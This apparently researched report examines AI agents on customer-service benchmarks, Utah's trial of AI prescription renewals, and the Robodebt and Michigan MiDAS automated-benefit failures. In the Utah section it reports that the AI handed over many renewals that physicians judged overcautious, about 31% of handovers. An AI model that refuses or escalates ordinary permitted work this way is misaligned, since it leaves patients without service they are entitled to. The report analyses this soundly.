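A scoring flaw had inflated other results. The benchmark treated an empty reply as a technical fault, retried it up to three times and excluded the trial if the reply was still empty. Qwen3.5 4B, a small model that often returned empty replies, scored 93% on the airline tasks under this rule and 29% when Yano and colleagues counted those replies as failures.

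A newer set of tasks is much harder because the agent doesn't start with the policy. In *τ-Knowledge*, a set of banking tasks that Shi, Zytek and colleagues released in March 2026, the agent has to find the relevant rules among roughly 700 linked documents. The best models succeeded on about 25.5% of first attempts, and their reliability fell sharply over repeated attempts. *Learning on the Job* (2026) notes that the best models reached only about 40% even when they were given the right documents.

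Scores have risen quickly since. Sierra, which made the benchmark, later reported about 63 points of room for improvement, which implies a best score of about 37%. The highest score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking* page is 51.3%, for Qwen3.8 Max. The two organisations may have set up their tests differently, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, an agent that completes about half of such requests is not ready to handle them alone.

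### Does reliability keep up with ability?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether models with higher average scores also behave more consistently. They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on a set of research tasks called GAIA and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They excluded the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

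They ran each task five times and measured the consistency of the outcomes as the average of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. At p = 90%, the score is 0.64.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, even though the researchers removed random variation from the models' settings where they could. Overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Many models handled tool failures well but did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. A customer who asks to "end my plan" may therefore get a different result from one who asks to "cancel my subscription".

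The newer models' stated confidence matched their accuracy better, and they broke the airline's rules less often. Both improvements matter for routine work. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which an office can check for with ordinary software.

The overall index is a debatable measure of what customers would notice. An agent scores lower if its steps or costs vary, even when it reaches the same correct refund. Auditors may care about the steps, but customers are unlikely to. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that these choices are subjective and that two benchmarks cover only a small range of work.

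METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, records how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating a model's success rate to those times. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at about an hour and its 80% horizon at about 15 minutes.

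METR's curve has the form

P = 1 / [1 + (t / h)^a],

where P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and a is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Horizons of 60 and 15 minutes imply that a is 1. The same curve then gives a 90% horizon of about 7 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 36 seconds. The last figure is a long extrapolation, and a few faulty tasks could change it a lot, but an office that needs 99% reliability can expect a much shorter horizon than the headline figure.

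Horizons have since grown many times longer. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of 16 hours or more at a 50% success rate, but warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. As horizons grow, reliability on tasks of a given length also improves, but with a delay. If horizons double every four months and the 80% horizon stays at a quarter of the 50% horizon, it will be about eight months before new models can complete 80% of the time the tasks that today's best models complete 50% of the time.

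### What benchmarks leave out

The customers in τ-bench are language models, and they make mistakes too. Yano and colleagues had another model sort the failures in the Japanese version of the shop tasks. It attributed 36 of GLM-5.2's 63 failures to the simulated customer and 23 to the agent. A simulated customer may also be easier to deal with than a real one, who might misremember a dose or change the subject. *CAST* describes a version called τ-trait, which gives the simulated customers different personalities and adds 20 tasks in remote healthcare.

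The records in these tests are also unusually clean and contain few of the mismatches that receptionists had to resolve in the British practices. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) adds one such problem to 87 of the shop tasks by including a second customer with the same name, city and postcode but a different street and email address. An agent that opens the first record it finds could refund the wrong person even if it follows every other rule.

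Mismatched data can stop an agent from completing a task. In a machine-translated Japanese version of τ-bench, customers' names stayed in English in the database, but the simulated customers gave them in Japanese script. The agents' searches failed, although a clerk might have recognised the names.

Contamination is a problem for any published test, because later models may have trained on the questions. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes a dispute over a paper in which general-purpose models beat specialist medical tools on popular benchmarks. OpenEvidence, the maker of one of the specialist tools, objected that the benchmarks were contaminated. It had a commercial reason to say so, but the objection is plausible for questions that have been online for years. An office can avoid the problem by testing systems on its own past cases, which no developer has seen.

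An organisation using AI for these tasks would have to repeat its tests whenever the system changes. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on rules with layers of exceptions, much like those for benefits and insurance. Between two rounds of testing, Opus 4.6's score rose from 89.7% to 98.5% on one set of rules, and GPT-5.4's rose from 96.6% to 100% on another. The researchers also withdrew an earlier claim about GPT-5.4 after a repeat test gave the opposite result. The changes were mostly improvements, but they came from updates to the models, the test software and the wording of prompts, at least one of which can change without notice to the customer.

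## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In Utah, real patients have been asking an AI system to renew their prescriptions, whereas benchmarks use simulated customers and tidy records. The system belongs to Doctronic, a company that offers a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39.

State and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. Utah can temporarily suspend some of its own rules to let a company test a product, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. In October 2025 it agreed to a 12-month sandbox for Doctronic. Doctronic began renewing prescriptions in December, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026), and the state announced the trial in January 2026.

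### One request from start to finish

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure. Both sides signed it, despite the word "draft" in the title. The agreement's list of drugs includes ramipril, so the 41-year-old woman in the earlier example could use the service if she lived in Utah.

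A patient opens an account, and an outside company confirms her identity. She then photographs her pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose from the picture and checks that the name on it is hers. If it can't, it gives her an email address for technical support rather than handing her request to a clinician.

Next, the system looks her up in Surescripts, a network that holds records of the prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes her request to a clinician licensed in Utah.

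The chatbot then asks what she takes ramipril for, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects, new symptoms or a recent illness. It also asks about allergies, blood tests, and other medicines and supplements. Her answers could reveal the ibuprofen she bought at a supermarket. The system compares her answers with clinical guidelines and either approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply or sends the request to a physician.

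The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians. A pharmacist can also measure the patient's blood pressure, which the chatbot cannot do (Drug Topics, 2026).

### The drug list and the review phases

The system can renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It cannot renew controlled drugs, which the law restricts because people may abuse them, or injections. The system cannot start a new drug or change a dose. Patients pay $4 for each renewal, according to eMarketer, and after a limited number of renewals they have to see a clinician.

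The drugs vary widely in risk. Some, such as the hay fever drug loratadine, are sold without a prescription. Others, such as apixaban, which prevents blood clots, can cause fatal bleeding.

Under the agreement, physicians check less as the trial goes on.

| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
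| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

The agreement counts patients, regardless of which drugs they take. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a different rule, under which physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewal is sent. The signed agreement does not contain this rule, but the state can amend the procedure in writing and may have adopted it later.

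A separate limit for each class of drug would be much safer. The 250 patients average little more than one for each of the 190 drugs, and common drugs such as statins would account for many of them. Physicians could therefore finish phase one without seeing any renewals of a rarely prescribed but risky drug. The list has roughly nine classes, so 250 requests in each would mean about 2,250 checks. Even then, if physicians found no dangerous errors in one class, the true rate there could be as high as about 1.2%.

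The agreement also lists measures to track, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no required level for any of them. The only definite condition for moving to the next phase is the number of patients. The state can still demand further safeguards or end the agreement at any time.

The latest reports put the trial in phase one. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described it as being in that phase after seven months. In October 2026, *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?*, from the Hungarian news site Origo, reported that a doctor still had to approve every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. In July, Doctronic had expected to switch to fully automated refills soon, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, an Associated Press report carried by KSL.

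Review in phase two may also be less strict than the agreement requires. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check a 10% sample of cases in that phase, whereas the agreement requires physicians to review them all. If five of 1,000 renewals contained a serious error, physicians reviewing every renewal could catch all five, but a random 10% sample would include none of them about 59% of the time.

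The original 12 months ended in October 2026, and the agreement allows one extension of up to a year. Nonalgorithmic described the service as open in November, so the state has presumably granted the extension.

### Five months of results

In May the state published Doctronic's results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and handed over the other 28%. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* mentions complications and the need for new laboratory tests as reasons for handing cases over. The table shows the published percentages as numbers per 1,000 cases, but the actual sample was small.

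| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second agreed with the AI | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Hand over | Physician agreed | 193 |
| Hand over | Physician thought it overcautious | 87 |

Needless handovers therefore made up about 9% of all cases and 31% of handovers. Adam Oskowitz, a physician who co-founded Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. The state's AI office also wants the system to be less overcautious in the long run, but wrote that "we aren't rushing to see that happen." Waiting is sensible because the results don't show how many more doubtful renewals the system would approve with a looser threshold.

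The table also shows why some reports put physicians' agreement with the AI at 91% and others at 97%. The AI recommended 720 renewals, and the first physician agreed with 655 of them (91%). A second physician reviewed only the 65 that the first had questioned, and agreed with the AI on about two-thirds of them. Counting every renewal that at least one physician approved raises the figure to 97%.

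No second physician reviewed the other 655. If second physicians had reviewed them as strictly as the first did, they would have questioned about 43, and both physicians would have approved only about 85% of the AI's recommendations. The 91% figure is the most useful of the three, because a patient's renewal normally depends on one doctor.

Some disagreement is ordinary variation between doctors. But the second physicians repeated about a third of the first physicians' objections, compared with only about 9% if the first had objected at random. Some of the renewals that drew objections probably had a real problem, unless the second physicians were deferring to the first.

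All the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so their agreement can't show whether the AI had missed something. They were also checking a recommendation the AI had already made, and doctors in the experiments described earlier often missed errors when checking AI recommendations.

Doctronic's older figure of 99.2% comes from a study of 500 urgent-care video and phone consultations, not renewals. Both of the company's founders helped write the study. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of the consultations, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. According to eMarketer, Utah officials and the company presented the 99.2% figure as agreement on renewals. But treating a new cough is a different problem from renewing a heart drug that a patient has taken for six years, where the main question is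 what has changed since the last prescription.

### January to September

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project later obtained the data Doctronic had reported to the state, and the radio station KUER published them on 22 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests from January to September. That is at most 26%, compared with 72% in the five-month report.

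The 72% is probably a share of the requests the AI assessed, while the 26% is a share of all requests. If the AI was still recommending renewal in 72% of the cases it assessed, fewer than 600 renewals would mean it assessed about 830 requests at most. The other 1,480 or so would have ended earlier, perhaps because the drug was not on the list, the photograph was unreadable or the patient gave up. Another possible explanation is that the AI became more cautious. The 26% is more useful to a clinic estimating how many phone calls the system would save, because patients whose requests fail will still need another way to get their tablets.

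A physician approves every renewal in phase one, so coverage is strictly zero. The 26% figure is an estimate of the share of requests the AI might complete if physicians stopped checking.

Both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on 13 renewals that raised safety concerns. If physicians reviewed just under 600 renewals, that is about 2.2%, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3% to 3.7%. At that rate, 10,000 unchecked renewals would include about 220 that two physicians would have objected to. Ordinary practice has no comparable figure, because two other doctors don't routinely check a renewal that a colleague has signed.

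Doctronic says there have been no adverse events. But physicians could stop any renewal before it reached the pharmacy, so this result reflects their review as well as the AI's decisions. Harm could also go unnoticed, since the agreement requires Doctronic to report only the harm it becomes aware of.

On its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and its physicians as a minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The state replied that the safeguards greatly limit the risk to typical users and block the dispensing of controlled drugs.

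The state has since started an independent review. According to Nonalgorithmic, the reviewers are ten volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor. They could contribute most by getting some patients' full medical records and checking whether the records would have changed the renewal decisions.

### Facts missing from the dispensing record

Doctors' main objection to the trial is that a renewal can depend on facts Doctronic doesn't have. In April 2026 a majority of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the trial immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after it took effect. Its chair, the family physician Alan Smith, has said that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their medical history or situation has changed. At a board meeting in March he said he feared nothing would happen "until we have some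 deaths," as KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reported.

The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused to suspend the trial because a physician was reviewing every renewal. This review addresses the board's concern only during phase one. Even then, the physician works from what the AI has collected, so they may not notice a missing laboratory result.

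Jaiswal and three colleagues made this argument more precisely in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August. They wrote that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" (quoted in Nonalgorithmic), and noted that public documents do not show that the system has access to a patient's laboratory results or physicians' notes.

Suppose the woman on ramipril had a blood test last month that showed dangerously high potassium, but nobody has told her the result. When the chatbot asks whether she has had her tests, she truthfully says yes, and all her answers are consistent with a safe renewal. Or suppose a hospital doctor stopped the drug. Surescripts would show a new prescription if the doctor had replaced it, but stopping a drug creates no new prescription.

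Not all critics oppose automating renewals. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes an article whose authors accept that it may help in carefully defined settings, especially if patients with chronic diseases take their medicines more consistently. The American College of Physicians objects to renewals without a physician's review at the time, partly because a refill request can be a chance to spot a worsening condition, a point Chen also made in 2003.

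### The state's reply

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) accepts that a full medical record can support a better decision than a list of filled prescriptions, for example when a hospital letter has stopped a drug but the prescription still looks active. But it argues that ordinary renewals often go through without this information too. Covering doctors work through queues of requests with little individual review, and telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients whose past records they have never seen. Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own file, for 30 days or the quantity last supplied.

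A chatbot that asks every patient the same detailed questions may well learn more than a doctor who signs a pile of prescriptions without asking any. But a doctor with access to the patient's record can check it when something looks odd, and receptionists may know things that aren't in it, as they did in the practices Swinglehurst studied. A pharmacist's emergency refill is a stopgap for when the prescriber can't be reached, while Doctronic can renew a drug for 90 days at a time.

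The office concedes much of this, writing that emergency doctors can examine the patient and that a local pharmacist may remember them. It also accepts that missing information matters most in the care of chronic disease, which is what Doctronic built its service for. Whether a dose is still right can depend on how kidney function or blood pressure has changed over months, which one conversation may not reveal.

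The memorandum sets out three options. The state could require Doctronic to obtain each patient's record or, if it can't, give the patient a free video consultation. It could require the company only to recommend these steps and record why patients decline. Or it could leave the rules unchanged. The office chose to recommend the steps without requiring them, because a strict rule might exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

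That figure overstates the problem. Under the strict rule, a patient without a regular doctor could still use the service by accepting the free consultation, so the rule would exclude only patients who refused both steps. The doctor could ask for a missing blood test, though the consultation itself would not provide one.

The office also relies on a claim that the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list attached to the agreement includes ramipril, metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid. Patients on these drugs have regular blood tests, and the memorandum gives kidney tests for metformin as an example of what a full record would supply. If the listed drugs do need monitoring, a strict rule would prevent more harm than the office assumed.

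### Changing the limits for individual drugs

The office went further for the drugs that worried doctors and pharmacists most. It proposed three kinds of change.

| Drug | Danger | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban and rivaroxaban (anticoagulants) and clopidogrel (an antiplatelet drug) | Bleeding | Ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, interacting drugs and recent or planned procedures before every refill; any "yes" goes to a physician. Require current laboratory results, a visit at about 90 days and reviews twice a year |
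| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Disturbed blood salts | Require a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at 90 days |

Removing flecainide is the simplest change, and it has little downside if few patients take the drug. The screening questions for anticoagulants keep renewals convenient for most patients, but they work only if patients notice and report symptoms. Requiring a test result directly addresses the missing data. For these drugs, the office was in effect proposing the strict rule it had rejected for the list as a whole.

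The choice of drugs looks somewhat arbitrary. Hydrochlorothiazide and furosemide are also diuretics that can disturb blood salts, and both are on the list, but the office proposed no similar rule for them. It seems to have chosen the drugs that board members had named in public, which is a reasonable start but not a systematic review.

A handover can be dangerous too, because a patient who runs out of apixaban while waiting for a blood test has a higher risk of stroke. The rule would be safer if the patient received a short supply, like the one-month supply of ramipril in the earlier example, while arranging the test.

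It is unclear how many of these proposals took effect. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported in November that the state had dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list, but did not name them. Flecainide is an obvious candidate. The report does not mention the screening questions or the blood tests.

### Patients who run out of tablets

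A delayed or missing renewal can also harm patients. *Letting AI process refills is the wrong solution to a pressing problem*, an emergency physician's article for MS NOW, describes a woman in her sixties who came to hospital at 11 p.m. because she had run out of blood-pressure tablets days earlier. She couldn't see her own doctor for weeks, and nobody would approve the prescription by phone. She waited four hours for a drug she had taken successfully for five years. The physician still opposes the trial because it takes doctors out of the decision and does nothing about the shortage of appointments.

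The state and the company both cite an estimate that links 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines. Renewals can prevent only some of these deaths. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, including for people who can't afford the drug. A faster renewal would not help people who forget their tablets or stop because of side effects.

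Patients who can't reach their own doctor may have options besides the AI, such as a $39 video visit with Doctronic or an emergency supply from a Utah pharmacist. The AI's advantages are that it costs $4 and is available at any hour.

Suppose 1,000 patients renew through the system, and 10% of them would otherwise have gone two weeks without their drug. The system then prevents 100 gaps in treatment. If physicians would have disputed 2.2% of the renewals, it also issues 22 doubtful ones. These numbers matter little if the drug is a hay-fever tablet. For an anticoagulant, whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on how many of the 100 gaps would have led to a stroke and how many of the 22 doubtful renewals would lead to bleeding.

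In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the state promised to use the trial to track adherence, access and costs as well as safety. Three months in, the AI office said it had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measures for later phases. To estimate the benefit properly, it would need to compare users with similar patients who renewed in the usual way.

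### Who is liable for a wrong renewal

When a doctor wrongly renews a prescription, the patient can complain to the licensing board or sue the doctor, whose insurer may pay. Jaiswal and colleagues count five parties who might share responsibility for a wrong renewal in Utah's trial: the developer, the physician who reviewed an earlier batch of cases, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service.

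The agreement protects the company and its physicians from the state's licensing authority, but patients keep their right to sue. Each renewal carries the name of a prescriber who may never have dealt with the patient, and the state has agreed not to discipline that prescriber for it.

Doctronic's terms of service make that right harder to use. Under the version the AI office reviewed in May, the company could not be liable for malpractice, its services created no doctor–patient relationship, and damages were capped at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient who renews one drug every month pays $24 in six months, so the cap would be $200.

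The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap on damages for renewals, arguing that Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgement. The company may not have made these changes by August, when Jaiswal and colleagues reported that the terms still denied a doctor–patient relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration.

The agreement also exempts Doctronic from the usual duty to give patients a medical record of the service. The company must still log every decision, so evidence about a wrong renewal should exist, but a patient might need a lawyer to get it.

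Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI. Insurance can pay a claim, but it does not settle who was at fault. Michelle Mello, a health-policy scholar at Stanford, says courts have not yet worked this out, mostly because few such cases have reached them (Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*). The maker of the eye-screening software IDx-DR has accepted contractual liability for its readings. A similar promise from Doctronic would help patients more than its insurance policy, which the company's own terms are meant to make unnecessary.

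Federal regulation is unsettled too. The FDA oversees software that directly affects medical decisions, but Doctronic regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which approval for one limited use quickly leads to broader ones. By the spring, Utah had approved a second company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric medicines. In October 2026 the state announced three more trials. In one, August AI will renew prescriptions for stable adults. Its system screens for drug interactions, gaps in treatment and suicidal thoughts, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). In another, Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for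 women with pelvic-floor problems.

The third company, Nolla Health, goes beyond renewals. Its app can write a first prescription for mild to moderate acne. The patient scans her face and fills in a medical history, and the software scores the acne and picks from eight creams and other skin treatments. A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

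A first prescription for acne may be safer to automate than a renewal of ramipril, even though it involves more judgement because someone has to diagnose the condition. Most of the relevant facts about acne are visible in the scan, and the likely side effects are redness and peeling. Whether ramipril is still safe depends on the patient's blood chemistry, which a scan cannot show. Whether a prescription is a renewal is therefore a poor guide to its risk, and a regulator would do better to consider what information each decision needs and how much harm an error could do.

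Utah has changed how it supervises these trials. August AI and Expect Fitness need written approval before they reduce human oversight, a requirement that was not in Doctronic's agreement. Nolla met with the medical licensing board before its launch, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee its prescription reviews.

The state has also signed agreements with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test AI tools, and plans to use outside evaluators, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Both health systems keep their own patients' records, so a renewal tool that runs inside one of them could look up a potassium result that Doctronic's chatbot can only ask the patient about.

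## Inquiries into automated benefit and insurance decisions

In Utah, a doctor still checks every renewal while the state learns how the system behaves. By contrast, Australia and the US state of Michigan removed most staff checks from their welfare benefit schemes and let software decide who had to pay money back. Courts, auditors and a royal commission have since examined both schemes, so we can see which faults lay in the software and which lay in decisions about how to use it.

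### Income averaging in Australia

Australian benefits for people out of work depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office's figures show what an employer paid over a longer period, often a year. From July 2015 to November 2019, a scheme that became known as Robodebt used the tax figures to look for overpaid benefits. It spread each person's pay evenly over the period, compared the result with the income they had declared each fortnight, and treated any excess as undeclared earnings.

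Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, then loses her job and lawfully claims benefit from January to June. She earned A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, but averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 for each of the 26.

If, for simplicity, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100, an income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450. Over her 13 fortnights on benefit, the software would calculate an overpayment of A$5,850, and the 10% penalty that the scheme often added would bring her debt to A$6,435, even though she owes nothing.

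Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Many people claim benefits because their earnings have stopped or vary, so exceptions like hers were a large part of the caseload. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* says that Peter Whiteford, a social-policy professor who analysed the government's data for the royal commission, warned about this in 2017.

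According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. When the government agreed in 2020 to refund the money, it put the number of debts at about 470,000.

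### A debt for not replying

Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services already matched tax records with benefit records. It used mismatches to choose about 20,000 files a year for review, picking those most likely to involve a large overpayment. A compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for more precise pay records before the department decided whether to claim a debt.

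According to the commission's account, reproduced in the legal blog barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), recipients now had to explain the mismatch themselves, usually online. If they didn't reply, or their explanation didn't resolve it, the software averaged their pay and raised a debt. The department planned to keep its staff out of most cases because the predicted savings depended on it.

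This shifted the burden of proof from the department to the person, who now had to show that they didn't owe money. That could mean finding payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business. The department deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off its letters to push people online, and its debt notices did not explain how the debt had been calculated.

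In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of recipients made contact. In September 2016 the department, which used to review 20,000 files a year, began sending 20,000 letters a week. At the pilots' response rate, about 12,000 of each week's letters would go unanswered, some because the recipient had moved.

Replying did not guarantee a correct result either. The letter asked people to confirm their employer and total pay, and many did so because the total was right, but nobody warned them that the software would then average it. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

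### The royal commission and the courts

The online system also had ordinary software faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. Better testing could have caught these faults, but fixing them would not have made debts based on averaging lawful. The averaging worked as the department intended, and the law required the department to use a person's actual income in each fortnight.

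Government lawyers had raised this problem in 2014, before the scheme began. The proposal sent to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely said that the method of assessing income would not change. The commission's 2023 report, quoted in the Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

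Outside checks failed partly because officials withheld information. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the system complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found, in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and another had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal. The Commission found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but that four other people referred to it had not. It did not recommend prosecutions because there was too little admissible evidence.

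A tribunal hearing individual recipients' appeals also rejected averaging many times. The government continued the scheme until the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the process broke the law. A successful appeal could cancel one person's debt without changing the rule that had produced it, so other recipients had to appeal separately.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies using automated decisions provide a clear route to review, explain the process in plain language, and publish their business rules and algorithms for independent experts to check. It also suggested a body with power to audit automated decisions. An outside expert could have found the scheme's central fault quickly by testing the averaging rule on a few irregular pay histories.

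In 2021 the government agreed to pay group members about A$112 million. Documents that the commission made public led to a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, which the Federal Court approved in June 2026. Of this, A$475 million is for compensation, including a A$35 million fee for the company that funded the litigation. About 125,000 people have registered, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026), so the remaining A$440 million comes to roughly A$3,500 each. Some relatives of people who died after receiving a debt can also claim. The scheme was part of a budget package that was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but it has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

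Assigning pay to the right fortnights can be difficult even when the payslips survive. In *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026), which reached the High Court of Australia, a young man's weekly payslips showed his total hours and pay but not which days he had worked. His pay weeks did not line up with his benefit fortnights, and he had also mistakenly reported his pay after tax, according to Australasian Lawyer's *High Court clarifies income apportionment rules in youth allowance debt case*. The court dismissed his appeal. It took years of litigation to settle the rule, after which a program could have done the arithmetic instantly.

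### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The state wanted to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Until August 2015, the system could accuse people of fraud and start collecting money without staff looking at the case.

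The system first compared claimants' declarations with employers' records. Where they differed, it could use a method much like Australia's. *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how the software averaged a claimant's income over a quarter and assigned it equally to every week. A man who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost his job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks. If he claimed for the last eight weeks and truthfully declared no income, the system would attribute $4,000 in undeclared earnings to him.

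The system then sent him an online multiple-choice questionnaire. A fixed set of if-then rules, called a logic tree, turned his response into a decision. Choosing certain answers or failing to return the questionnaire led to a finding of fraud, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The questionnaire did not explain what had triggered the suspicion, so an honest claimant might not know what to correct.

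Fraud requires intent, which a mismatch between two records cannot establish. Northern Express (2025) describes a claimant whose part-time job paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, while her employer reported what she had earned in each week. The system treated the mismatch as fraud. It took her a year and a half to clear her name, and she learned the details of the accusation only near the end.

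The penalty was four times the disputed amount, so a claimant accused over $2,000 in benefits could owe $10,000, including the original sum. The state could take this from wages and tax refunds, often without ensuring that the person had received a notice, according to Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019).

After federal officials raised concerns, the agency reviewed 22,427 of the automated decisions and found 93% of them wrong, or about 20,900. Another tally, in a document held by the Maryland General Assembly, covers 40,195 cases decided by algorithm alone and gives an error rate of 85%, or about 34,000 people. Someone cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake, but the fourfold penalty was for fraud.

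The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency also reviewed cases in which staff had taken some part, and had overturned 6,872 of the first 14,454, or 47.5%. Staff may have caught many of the software's errors, although these cases may also have differed from the fully automated ones in other ways. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged quarterly wages, and having staff involved did not help much if they accepted the inaccurate average.

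The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval of a $20 million settlement. The class had only about 3,000 members. According to the Attorney General's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022), Michigan's highest court had limited it to people from whom the state first collected money on or after 9 March 2015. Many people accused earlier received nothing from this settlement, however strong their case.

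### Which faults belonged to the software

Neither scheme needed machine learning, since averaging takes only division and a clerk could follow a logic tree's conditions on paper. Because each program applied its rule to everyone, its errors were correlated. A better prediction model would not have fixed most of the problems.

| Kind of fault | Robodebt | MiDAS | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
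| Software | Deleted some declared income and counted some twice | Not clearly separable from the rules it followed | Testing on past cases |
| Rule | Assumed equal pay every fortnight | Assumed equal pay every week | Using pay records for the right dates |
| Law | Claimed debts the law did not support | Inferred intent from a mismatch or silence | Independent legal review before launch |
| Procedure | Made people disprove debts | Punished people who didn't answer | Treating silence as a reason to make contact |
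| Management | Continued despite warnings and tribunal decisions | Ran for almost two years without staff review | Stopping when samples or appeals reveal a pattern |

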